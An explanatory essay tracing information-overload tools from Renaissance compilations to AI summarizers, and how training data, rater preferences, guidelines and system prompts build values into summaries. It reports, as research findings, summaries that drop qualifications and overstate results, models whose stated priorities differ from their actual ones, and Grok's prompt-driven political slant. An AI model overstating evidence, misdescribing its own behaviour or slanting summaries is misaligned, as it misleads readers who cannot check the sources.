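# What past information-overload tools reveal about the values built into AI summarizers

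## How people have coped with too much to read, from excerpt collections to AI summaries

Information overload means having more to read than one has time for. Readers have complained of it since antiquity and have long relied on tools that reduce their reading, such as shortened books, collections of excerpts, bibliographies, indexes and encyclopedias. The newest of these tools is the AI summarizer, which answers a question or shortens texts by choosing, ordering and rewording material from sources. It is built on a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it. All these tools leave out most of the material, so something has to determine which part the reader gets.

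The best-known complaints come from early modern Europe, after Gutenberg's press. Conrad Gessner, a Swiss naturalist, tried to catalogue every known book in his *Bibliotheca universalis* of 1545. In the preface he called the abundance of books "confusing and harmful" and asked kings, princes and the learned to do something about it. By 1685 the French scholar Adrien Baillet feared a return to the barbarism that followed the fall of Rome, unless someone separated the books worth saving from the rest. His own remedy, a collection of learned judgments on authors, ran to nine volumes and was only half finished.

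The historian Ann Blair (2003), in *Reading Strategies for Coping With Information Overload ca. 1550-1700*, traces complaints about having too much to read back well before print. In the first century, Seneca mocked people who collected more books than they could read. In 1255, Vincent of Beauvais gave three reasons for condensing everything he had read into one compendium: the multitude of books, the shortness of time and the slipperiness of memory. The problem was not only European. James Delbourgo (2011), reviewing Blair's book *Too Much to Know*, notes that Byzantium, medieval Islam and China all produced large bodies of reference writing.

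Print gave many more people too much to read. In the introduction to *Too Much to Know*, Blair writes that a much broader part of the educated public now felt overloaded and looked for remedies. The size of private libraries gives a rough idea of the growth, though owners did not necessarily read all their books. A French royal magistrate of the late fifteenth century typically owned about sixty books. Montaigne, a hundred years later, had about a thousand, and Montesquieu had more than three thousand in the early eighteenth century.

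### The older tools

An epitome is a shortened version of a book that people read in place of the original. It covers the whole argument or story, but mostly in the epitomizer's words.

Unlike an abridgment, a collection of excerpts, or florilegium, keeps the author's words but loses the argument around them. The compiler copies passages word for word and files them under topical headings, where a preacher or student can find something to quote. Francis Bacon thought that, as a way of taking notes, headings were "of far more profit and use" than abridgment. Collections of excerpts also seem to have sold well. Domenico Nani Mirabelli's *Polyanthea* went through more than forty editions and had grown to 2.5 million words by the early seventeenth century.

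A bibliography lists books rather than condensing them, sometimes with a note on their contents or a judgment of their worth. Readers use it to learn which books exist, and those who depend on it may never hear of a book it omits.

The alphabetical index, in use since the thirteenth century, lets a reader turn straight to the page on one topic and skip the rest. Gessner recommended making one from slips of paper, either handwritten or cut from a spare copy of the book, and putting them in order before gluing them down. Someone still has to choose the keywords, and Blair found old copies in which readers had moved entries to the words they would have looked under.

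Encyclopedias cover a wide range of subjects in articles. The *Encyclopédie*, which Denis Diderot and Jean le Rond d'Alembert began publishing in Paris in 1751, had well over a hundred contributors and linked its articles with cross-references. William Smellie, who compiled most of the first *Encyclopaedia Britannica* (1768-71), worked largely from other people's books and joked that he had made it with a pair of scissors. Volunteers have written and edited Wikipedia since 2001, and because it is online, its length isn't limited by paper. Its English edition had reached an estimated 2.5 billion words by June 2011, compared with 40 million in the 1985 *Britannica*.

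A scientific abstract condenses a research paper into a paragraph, which the paper's authors usually write today. Abstracting journals such as *Chemical Abstracts*, founded in 1907, collected thousands of abstracts so that chemists could decide which papers to send for.

News agencies send newspapers far more stories than any paper can print. An editor at each paper picks some of this "wire copy" and cuts it to fit, traditionally from the bottom, because agency reporters put what they judge most important at the top. The reporter's ordering therefore largely determines in advance what readers will miss.

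Readers never agreed on whether such shortcuts did them good. Gabriel Naudé, a French librarian, urged every library to buy reference works, which people consult rather than read through, because life was short and a learned man now had so much to know. He also told of a scholar of some reputation who owned fifty dictionaries. The man copied a page on a difficult word from one of them and told a friend that people would think it had taken him two days. The Jesuit Jeremias Drexel, who wrote a popular manual on note-taking in 1638, objected that the big compilations mutilated passages and names, left out page and chapter numbers, and drew on only a few authors. He also complained that one of them cost seventy florins before binding. He wrote that a reader would drink more safely from the source, even if he drank less. Yet he assumed that his own readers had a few of these volumes at hand.

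The quarrel about quality was also about whose judgment determined what was selected. Readers who took their own notes worked slowly, but they decided what mattered. Daniel Georg Morhof, a German scholar, advised those who could afford it to hire learned assistants who would apply their employer's judgment in collecting. Bacon offered advice on picking such "gatherers" and warned that great clerks are not always the wisest men. Buyers of a printed compilation could not instruct the compiler, who had already made the choices. Blair writes that readers who relied on professional compilers sometimes gave up personal judgment to save time.

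### What an AI summarizer does with a question

OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher asking for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein on the surface of certain immune cells. ChatGPT typically rewrites the question as one or more search queries, such as "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", and sends those to a search provider. After going over the results, it may send narrower queries, such as "CHS-114 conference 2025", which is about one experimental CCR8 drug that the researcher didn't mention.

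Other companies' systems work in much the same way. Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes how Claude decides when to search, receives the results, may search again several times, and then answers with cited sources. Google's 2026 guide for website owners describes a step called query fan-out, in which the model generates a set of related queries that run at the same time. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, these might include one for the best herbicides and one for removing weeds without chemicals. If only the first query ran, the answer would probably be quite different.

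Google next retrieves pages using ranking systems that also serve its ordinary search. It considers only pages that are in its index and eligible to appear in ordinary search results with a snippet of text. The system then places passages from those pages in the model's input, next to the user's question. The model writes its answer from that input, though its training also affects what it picks out and how it phrases things. Engineers call this process retrieval-augmented generation. A page that never reached the input can affect the answer only through what the model learned in training.

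Last, the system attaches citations, which *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) defines as references to web addresses that the platform identifies as supporting the response. The platform can be wrong about that support. OpenAI warns that search results and citations may be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to check the sources. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit that put 712 queries on politics, health and the environment to four systems, counted an average of 14.7 cited sources per answer from ChatGPT, 8.4 from Copilot, 7.9 from Perplexity and 7.3 from Gemini. A small share of the answers cited nothing, and the audit interprets this as a sign that the models sometimes rely on what they learned in training.

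Much of this would have looked familiar to a Renaissance compiler, who also searched other people's books, copied the useful parts and put them under headings. But the *Polyanthea* was a fixed text, so a critic like Drexel could list the faults in one copy for everyone who owned that edition. An AI summarizer composes a new text for each question, and wording the question differently may set off different searches and produce a different answer. A critic has to collect hundreds of answers to find the faults.

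### How many people read these summaries

At Google's developer conference in May 2026, chief executive Sundar Pichai said AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with Google's search results, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users (*I/O 2026*). AI Mode, a conversational version of Google Search, had passed 1 billion. Google has since combined the two into a single search experience, according to its *Q2 2026 earnings call*. In August, the company announced that its separate Gemini app had also passed 1 billion monthly users.

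These figures measure reach. Pichai did not define an active user, and a person can be shown an Overview without wanting it or reading past its first line. Surveys come closer to measuring what people notice. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, 54% of respondents across six countries recalled seeing an AI-generated answer to one of their searches in the previous week.

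Far fewer people deliberately go to a chatbot for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people did so weekly, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called AI their main source of news. Of those who used chatbots for news, 34% asked for summaries, and in Canada and the United Kingdom summarizing was the most common use. So most people who see an AI summary probably come across it in a search engine while looking for something else, unlike the buyer of an eight-volume compilation, who knew he was buying one.

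### Built-in values

A built-in value is a standing preference in a tool that affects what readers see without their having asked for it. "Preference" here means only that the output consistently leans the same way, whether or not anyone intended it.

Built-in values differ from factual errors because they can survive a check against the source. If ChatGPT gives the wrong date for a drug trial, anyone who opens the source can see the mistake, and OpenAI would presumably want to fix it. The Digital Orientalist's *Loss by Omission* (2026) describes asking Claude for a poem about a hetaira, a courtesan in ancient Greece. The poem alluded to her work as an entertainer but did not refer to sex work. Hetairai did entertain, so a fact-checker would have nothing to correct on that point, but a reader new to the subject would still get a sanitized picture. A poem is not a summary, and someone would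 have to find the same softening across many requests to establish a built-in value. The two categories can also overlap, since a tool whose mistakes all favour one side is both inaccurate and biased.

AI tools can also filter by preferences the reader has stated. ChatGPT can store notes about a user, which OpenAI calls memories. If someone has mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco, and later asks for nearby restaurants, the system may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". That narrows the results a lot, but by criteria the user supplied. It is less clear that the user chose the filter if they have forgotten the remark or made it for some other purpose. This hardly matters for restaurants, but it would matter more if a passing comment about politics shaped a summary of the news a month later.

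A built-in value is not necessarily a fault. According to the Reuters Institute, Google turns off AI Overviews for certain news queries, especially breaking stories, and shows original reporting instead. Readers did not ask for this rule, but many would approve of it. OpenAI ranks search results by "multiple factors" intended to help people find relevant and reliable information. Few would object to that aim, but users do not choose the factors or their weights.

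Such values can enter through four decisions, which the makers of older tools also faced. The first is selection, or which sources or passages to use. In the CCR8 example, the system could use a company's press release, a journal article or both. The second is omission, which covers what to leave out of that material, such as a drug's side effects, and whether to tell the reader that anything is missing. The third is order, which determines which drug comes first and which is left to the last paragraph, which a hurried reader may never reach. Google uses ordering as a selling point. Pichai presented Daily Brief, a morning digest of a user's inbox, calendar and tasks, as "prioritizing" the material as well as summarizing it. The fourth is wording. The same early trial result can be called "promising" or "preliminary", and both words may be accurate.

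## Can a summary be neutral?

A short argument suggests that no summarizer can merely report what its sources contain. A tool that did so would seem to need no values.

1. A summary leaves out most of its source.
2. Choosing what to leave out requires a standard of importance.
3. The source does not supply that standard.
4. Standards of importance depend on purposes and values.

If all four premises hold, every summary reflects some value, even when each sentence in it is true. That value may be only a preference for results over methods, and it may come from the reader rather than the tool.

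The first premise is nearly true by definition. The obvious exception is a source that repeats itself, though whether cutting the repetition loses anything depends on what counts as a loss. If a speaker uses a refrain six times, cutting five of them keeps all the information but loses the emphasis.

### Measuring what a summary loses

Engineers run into the second premise whenever they shrink a recording or a picture. The branch of mathematics that deals with it is rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, explain that one has to define the "goodness" of a representation before asking how good a short one can be. The central formula gives the shortest description that keeps the average loss within a limit:

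R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all rules p(x̂|x) for which the average of d(x, x̂) is at most D

X is the original and X̂ is the shortened version. The rule p(x̂|x) gives the probability that an original x is shortened to x̂. The mutual information I(X; X̂) measures, in bits, how much information the shortened version contains about the original. The distortion measure d(x, x̂) rates how bad it is to have x̂ in place of x. The average distortion accounts for how often each original occurs. D is the largest acceptable average distortion, and R(D) is the smallest number of bits per item that can keep the average within that limit.

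Suppose a weather station records each day as wet or dry, where both are equally likely and the days are independent. A perfect record needs one bit per day. If every wrong day counts equally, the formula shows that a record with 11% of its days wrong needs only half a bit per day. But counting errors equally means someone has decided that recording a wet day as dry is no worse than recording a dry day as wet. A farmer with hay drying in the field would probably think it is worse. Without d, there is no limit on the loss, so the minimum falls to zero bits and an empty file is as good as any other.

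Engineers don't agree on the distortion measure d even for sounds and images. Squared error is the most popular choice, but Cover and Thomas point out that shifting a speech recording slightly in time produces a large squared error, though a listener would hear almost no difference. Niesen, Shah and Wornell (2007) noted that measures meant to match human vision used quite different settings, and studied how a code designed for one measure performs under another.

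The choice is even wider for text. Arda and Yener (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, extended the theory to summaries and described the search for the best measure as an active research topic. They used the distance between the numerical representations that a language model assigns to the text and to its summary. *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (2025) instead uses the percentage of questions that a summary leaves unanswered, which is easier to interpret but depends on which questions are chosen. According to *An information theoretic model for summarization, and some basic results* (2019), summarization differs from ordinary compression partly because it must account for how important information is, not only how likely it is.

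Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, proposes a formula for that importance. It divides a text into units of information and scores each one:

importance = sᵅ / kᵝ, rescaled so that all the scores add up to 1

Here s is the unit's share of the source, k is its share of what the reader already knows, and α and β set how much each share counts. Suppose a pay dispute makes up 20% of an article and 10% of the reader's background knowledge, while a court order makes up 10% of the article and 2% of that knowledge. With α and β both at 1, the court order scores 5 and the pay dispute scores 2 before rescaling. If β drops to 0.25, the pay dispute scores higher, at about 0.36 to the court order's 0.27.

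Peyrard derives the formula from a few reasonable requirements. One is that the less familiar of two equally prominent units should score higher. The formula does capture something about importance. In tests on news summaries, Peyrard set the weights α and β to 1 and got a rank correlation of 0.29 with human judgments, against 0.23 for the best of the older methods. But the requirements do not fix α, β or the reader's background knowledge, so a person has to choose them.

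### Two accurate summaries of one strike

Imagine a newspaper report on a bus strike that contains eight facts. The table rates each fact from 0 to 3 for how much it tells a reader about wages, disorder and the law. Ruth, a union official, gives wages a weight of 6, disorder 1 and law 3. Karl, who runs a shop opposite the depot, gives wages 1, disorder 6 and law 3. A fact's worth to each reader is the sum of its three ratings, each multiplied by the weight that reader gives the topic.

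| Fact | Wages | Disorder | Law | Worth to Ruth | Worth to Karl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drivers' pay has fallen 9% after inflation since 2022 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 3 |
| 2. The company offers a 2% rise and the union wants 6% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 3 |
| 3. The company's managers received bonuses last year | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 4. The strike has left 60,000 passengers without a bus | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
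| 5. Police arrested four pickets after a fight at the depot | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 21 |
| 6. Pickets held up an ambulance for ten minutes | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 18 |
| 7. A court found that the strike ballot was lawful | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 8. A judge ordered pickets to stay 50 metres from the gates | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Total | | | | 70 | 85 |

Ruth's best three-fact summary uses facts 1, 2 and 7: drivers whose pay has fallen 9% want a 6% rise, the company offers 2%, and a court found their ballot lawful. It leaves out 25 of her 70 points, or 36%. Karl's best summary uses facts 5, 6 and 8: police arrested four pickets after a fight, pickets held up an ambulance, and a judge ordered them away from the gates. It leaves out 33% of his points. If they swap summaries, Ruth loses 76% of her points and Karl loses 82% of his.

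Both summaries are accurate, and both mention the courts. But a newcomer who read only Ruth's would probably picture underpaid workers acting within the law, while one who read only Karl's would picture a mob that a judge had to restrain.

Giving the three subjects equal weight does not solve the problem. The arrests and the judge's order then rank highest because each concerns two subjects, and four other facts tie for third place. That summary leans toward Karl's side, although nobody gave disorder more weight. The ratings from 0 to 3 are also open to dispute, since Ruth might argue that a lawful ballot is relevant to disorder too.

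### Can the source settle what matters?

Ruth and Karl are imaginary, but real experts also disagree about importance. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), 18 experts rated how important it was for a summary to answer various questions. They agreed fairly well on meeting transcripts, with an average rank correlation of 0.60, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.46 for abstracts of medical trials, 0.26 for the related-work sections of computational linguistics papers, and 0.16 for the discussion sections of astrophysics papers. If the texts alone determined what mattered, people trained in the same field should agree more than that. The figures are rough, since each kind of text had only three to five raters, and few people ever need to summarize a related-work section.

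All three physicians, however, gave top marks to a trial's main intervention and its statistical results. Their reasons came from their work, such as whether the study would affect their decisions. A patient reading the same abstract might care more about side effects. So experts may agree because they share a purpose, which fits the fourth premise.

Authors give clues about what matters by putting some things first and repeating others, and Peyrard notes that most automatic summarizers have looked for the topics that recur most often. One can define a "least biased" summary, in a technical sense, as the one that matches the proportions of the source and adds as little as possible. This is sensible for a reader who trusts the author's emphasis. An investor reading a company's annual report may not, because the company could mention the most important risk only once, near the end. Somebody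 therefore has to decide whether to follow the author's emphasis and, when several sources differ in emphasis, how much each one counts.

### Copying in good faith

Renaissance compilers had a simpler answer. They copied other people's words and left the judging to others. In 1565, Theodor Zwinger, a scholar in Basel, published the *Theatrum humanae vitae*, a huge collection of examples of human behaviour. Bryan Alexander, reviewing Blair's *Too Much to Know*, quotes Zwinger's view that the collector's task is "to report in good faith the words and writings of others". Alexander compares this to Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.

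Zwinger's position that the compiler is responsible for the accuracy of the copy, and the original author for the claim, has considerable merit. An AI summarizer that copied sentences and cited them, instead of rewriting them, could be defended in the same way. It also wouldn't have to choose between "promising" and "preliminary", because it would keep the source's wording.

But Zwinger had to arrange the extracts in his book. Zedelmaier (2008) describes how the *Theatrum* fits them into a finely divided order of headings, and its table of contents, which NYU reproduces from Blair's book, branches like a tree. The same story about a man who kills a tyrant, word for word, would teach one lesson under "courage" and another under "treachery". Selection is a bigger problem than arrangement. Ruth's and Karl's summaries could each consist of three sentences copied from the newspaper and still leave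 opposite impressions.

### When the reader sets the standard

A summary can also apply the reader's own values. Karl can ask for arrests and court orders, and Ruth can ask about pay. Peyrard's formula allows for this by treating topics that interest a reader as little known to that reader, which raises their scores. The summary still reflects values, but they come from the reader instead of being built into the summarizer. This objection doesn't refute the argument, but it removes much of the worry about it.

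In practice, readers seldom specify what they want in enough detail. Someone who asks "What's going on with the bus strike?" names a subject but doesn't say which parts of it matter most, so the tool has to decide. Karl also can't ask about the ruling on the ballot if he has never heard of it.

He also can't learn a model's priorities just by asking it. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* also examined 13 models, using summaries of different lengths to see which information they kept as space shrank. Each model's priorities were very stable, with a correlation of 0.98 between runs, but they correlated at only 0.24 on average with the experts' ratings. When the researchers asked the models to rate the same questions directly, the ratings correlated at 0.33 with the priorities shown in their summaries. For trial abstracts, physicians rated statistical results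 5 out of 5 and the models rated them 4, but the models' summaries implied a rating of about 2.5. The stronger models described their own priorities somewhat better, and the newest one tested was GPT-4o, from 2024, so current systems may do better still. The expert ratings are also an imperfect standard, since people may not write summaries that match what they say is important.

### Degrees of neutrality

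*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argues that no AI system can fully achieve it. A moderate position is still a position, and staying silent tends to help whichever side is stronger. Even a factual answer can seem partisan. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model gives the current share, it may appear to endorse it.

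Fisher and colleagues still propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that it "can be a matter of degree". A model can refuse a question, give related information without answering directly, present all reasonable views, or label its answer as biased. A whole system can treat all users and comparable topics alike, mirror each user's outlook, or come with a public account of its leanings. The last approach is to have many systems with different leanings. They compare the eight on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control, and each falls short on at least one of these criteria. Some also conflict, since a system can't both treat all users alike and mirror each user's outlook.

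The strike report shows why it makes sense to treat neutrality as a matter of degree. A summary made of facts 1, 5 and 8 (the fall in pay, the arrests and the judge's order) loses 54% of what matters to Ruth and 51% of what matters to Karl. It is neither reader's favourite, but its losses are far more even than those of the other two summaries, so one can reasonably call it more neutral between these two readers. It still omits the lawful ballot and any information for passengers about how badly the strike has hit the buses.

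Neutrality cannot sensibly mean having no effect on what people believe. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, expects AI systems to summarize the news for most people and so influence their politics. Stray also argues that a machine trained to have no influence "would lie to try to prevent you from changing your mind" (reported in Tech and Social Cohesion's *The AI changed my mind. Should it?*). If learning that the ballot was lawful would change Karl's view of the strike, a summarizer could avoid influencing him only by hiding that fact.

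A year later, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) partly answered Fisher and colleagues by proposing a testable definition of neutrality in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They call an answer neutral if neither side's approval could rise without the other's falling, and the two sides approve of it as equally as possible. They had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 contested issues, such as abortion and gun control. One kind of answer gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence on the trade-offs. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. Answers written entirely from a participant's own side scored only slightly higher, at about 0.75. The default answers from OpenAI's GPT 5.4 were less even, at 0.60 and 0.72.

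Balance was less popular on some issues. When the answer included both sides, approval fell by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on shifting money away from the police. Stray and colleagues attribute this to people disapproving of giving the other side any space. They also acknowledge that some people would rather weight each side by its number of supporters than count the two equally, so their definition also rests on a value judgment.

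Approval is probably a better test for answers about values than for summaries of events. The issues in the study were deliberately about policy preferences, not disputed facts. Readers who have never heard of the ruling on the ballot can't mark a summary down for omitting it. A summary could also please both sides by leaving out whatever embarrasses either.

Researchers can also compare how a model treats matched requests. *Clash of Languages* (2026) describes asking a model to argue for a policy and then against it. A second model is used to check whether the two answers are equally good and whether the first model refuses or hedges more in one of them. A model's neutrality, measured this way, shifts with the language of the request, so a good score in English does not guarantee a good score in another language.

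*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) sets a narrower standard, under which a company's model should not favour views or information because they serve the company's interests. This standard would not help anyone choose between Ruth's summary and Karl's, but a company could fully meet it, for instance by making sure its model reports the company's own scandals as readily as its competitors'.

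## How values get into an AI summarizer

When an AI model summarizes the bus strike in three sentences, it has to keep some facts and drop others. Its standard of importance comes from the texts it was trained on, people's ratings of its answers, the developer's guidelines, the operator's instructions and the search results it receives. Presumably nobody at OpenAI or Google ever wrote down whether a lawful ballot matters more than four arrests. At a newspaper, an editor who wants every strike report to mention court rulings can put that in the style guide, and a reporter who disagrees knows whom to argue with.

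### The texts a model learns from

In pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text and adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters) to make the actual continuation more likely. Most of the texts come from the web. This procedure doesn't mark which sentences are true or important. If most reports on strikes mention disorder before pay, the model will tend to do the same. The mix of texts therefore matters, and it depends partly on who publishes a lot for free.

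Governments influence the text that language models are trained on. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. They looked for long runs of words that also appear in news articles scripted or promoted by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents (1.64% of the total), about 41 times the number that come from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still take in most of this text.

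Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving extra pretraining to Llama 2 13B, an open model originally trained on little Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to Chinese questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, as did random Chinese web text. Training on 64,000 scripted articles changed the model's description of China from an autocracy to a democracy.

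Outsiders can't run this experiment on commercial models, so the team asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions unrelated to China. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the team reports replicating the result on the newest models available at publication. This comparison alone can't establish the cause, because ordinary Chinese writing may also be more favourable to China than English writing is. The extra-pretraining experiment is better evidence of the cause, though nobody outside the companies knows how closely it resembles commercial training.

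How much state media a model takes in depends heavily on the language. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that state media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in a large web collection, but only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025. Within that English share, the part from outlets under government control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025 when 2025 labels are applied to every year, or from 33% to 82% with 2022 labels. Li and colleagues attribute the recent jump mainly to independent outlets increasingly blocking the programs that collect web pages. A public broadcaster that keeps its articles away from AI companies gives government-run outlets a larger share of what is left, probably without meaning to.

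Some developers choose the mix of training data deliberately. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian-language text on topics where Russian law suppresses opposing views, on the grounds that the web would otherwise supply only the state-endorsed view. One can disagree with that decision, but the developers explain it, as an editor might.

### What raters reward

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow a request such as "summarize this". Developers usually fine-tune it on example answers and then turn to preference training. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied this method to summaries of Reddit posts. They paid people to look at two summaries of the same post and pick the better one. From about 65,000 such comparisons they trained a second model, called a reward model, to give each summary a score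 that predicts the raters' choices. Its training minimizes this quantity, the pairwise loss, written here in slightly simplified notation:

loss(θ) = −E[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ]

Here x is the original text, y_w is the summary the rater preferred, and y_l is the one the rater rejected. The reward model, with parameters θ, gives a summary y the score r_θ(x, y). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the two scores into the predicted probability that a rater prefers y_w. E is the average over all the comparisons, and log is the natural logarithm. Because of the minus sign, the loss is small when the reward model assigns a high probability to the raters' choices.

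Suppose the source describes a small drug trial. One summary reads "The drug relieves back pain", and the other reads "The drug relieved back pain in a small trial, but the effect may not last". Raters pick the confident version in 70% of such pairs. If d is the confident summary's score minus the qualified summary's score, the average loss is:

−0.7 log σ(d) − 0.3 log σ(−d)

The slope of this expression is σ(d) − 0.7, so the loss is smallest when σ(d) = 0.7. That means eᵈ = 0.7/0.3, and d = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The confident summary now scores about 0.85 points higher. The formula doesn't include the raters' reasons for their choices. Some may have liked the shorter sentence, and others may not have checked the source.

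The developer then trains the summarizer to earn high scores. If the score were all that counted, the best strategy would be to write the confident version every time, and the raters who wanted the qualification in 30% of the pairs would have no influence at all. In practice, developers also penalize the model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the ideal outcome of such training, which for two summaries comes down to:

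new odds = old odds × e^(βd)

The setting β determines how much the reward counts relative to the penalty. If the model used to write both versions equally often, it will write the confident one 70% of the time when β is 1, 93% when β is 3 and 99% when β is 5. Even a model that used to include the qualification three times out of four would drop it 96% of the time when β is 5. Real training only approximates this formula, but the formula shows how a moderate majority among raters can lead a model to write the version they prefer nearly every time. By the same arithmetic, the qualifications would stay if the developer taught raters to look for missing ones and they picked the qualified summary 70% of the time.

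Newer methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) skip the separate reward model, but according to *The Neutral Mask* (2026) they optimize the same objective, so the same arithmetic applies.

Actual raters seem to disfavour hedging much less than 70 to 30. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined four sets of comparisons, including one for summaries, and found hedging words in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Raters did not favour emphatic certainty either. A reward model trained on these data penalised hedging much more strongly, giving plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. By the formula above, that gap would mean raters prefer the plain statement more than 99% of the time. But the test used openings such as "I think it's" instead of full answers, so the gap may be smaller in normal use.

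Newer models still have this problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, most of them close to the best available. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer to a question, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. They reduced this bias considerably by removing one direction from the reward model's internal representation, so a developer who checks for the bias can reduce it.

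A qualification like "in a small trial" is part of a finding, whereas "I'm not entirely sure" expresses doubt about the model's own answer. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured the loss of qualifications that were part of findings in 4,900 summaries by ten models. Compared with expert-written summaries of the same medical articles, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad, unrestricted conclusion. Asking the models for accuracy made the problem slightly worse. The study did not test whether preference training was the cause. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect, so a summarizer can avoid the problem.

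### Political lean before and after tuning

Researchers can compare a base model, which has only had pretraining, with the tuned version that the public uses. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this for three pairs of models in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, using 46 questions from a survey of American voters. On their scale, strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4. Before tuning, Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3 were near the centre and Llama 3.1 70B was at −1.7. After tuning, all three were at about −2.75, a shift of 3.4 points for Qwen, 2.9 for Falcon and 1.0 for Llama. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces the Democratic lean or greatly amplifies it. Tuning includes both the example answers and the preference training, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

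In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) put more weight on pretraining. They sampled the training texts of three open models and found between 1.66 and 6.29 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, although about 95% of pretraining documents had no clear lean. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the texts correlated with those in the models' answers at an average of 0.88. One model, OLMo 3, already leaned the same way before tuning. Eight issues is a small sample, and the correlation doesn't show that different texts would have produced different answers.

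The two results may be compatible. Base models often give irrelevant or nonsensical answers, and *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) points out that this noise can make their lean look weaker than it is, so tuning may partly reveal a lean that was already there. The paper also notes that a lean acquired in tuning need not be deliberate, since raters may follow the norms around them or guess what their employer wants. However, all these studies tested models on opinion questions, and a model whose survey answers favour higher welfare spending won't necessarily slant a summary of a strike.

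Pretraining can even affect the reward model, because developers build it from a language model. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same human preferences, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model gave its highest to "Freedom".

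### Written guidelines

Developers also write down how they want a model to behave. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec and, since 2025, a text on defining and evaluating political bias. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) cites both. These documents are the closest thing an AI summarizer has to an editor's style guide. But a guideline affects a model only when someone uses it, for example by instructing raters to follow it or including it in the model's input.

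A summarizer can fail to fully reflect the standard its designers set. Stiennon and colleagues had a clear standard, which was how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who will read only the summary. They trained their raters, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. The raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, but the researchers, who had written the standard, agreed with one another on only 73%. The model also learned to write longer summaries, which the researchers had not intended, and the added length accounted for part of its improved ratings.

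*The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical essay, argues that the same thing happens to honesty. Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, includes truthfulness among its written principles. The essay argues that the model will still learn to give confident, slightly wrong answers if raters often choose them over hedged, accurate ones. The evidence on reward models makes this plausible, but it doesn't show how far any particular company's guidelines fail.

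### The system prompt and the changes to Grok

An operator can edit the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question, to change the model's behaviour without any training. The best-known case is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that also answers users on his social network X. In early July 2025, after Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", xAI added two instructions. According to the NBC News story *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update*, Grok's responses "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", and it should "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased".

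Users soon noticed a difference in Grok's answers. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok had cited the conservative Heritage Foundation in telling one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". The New York Times put a set of political questions to successive versions of Grok. According to the AI news site The Decoder, xAI's updates had moved more than half the answers to the right by 11 July, especially on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. The instructions had a strong effect, but they did not override everything the model had learned in training.

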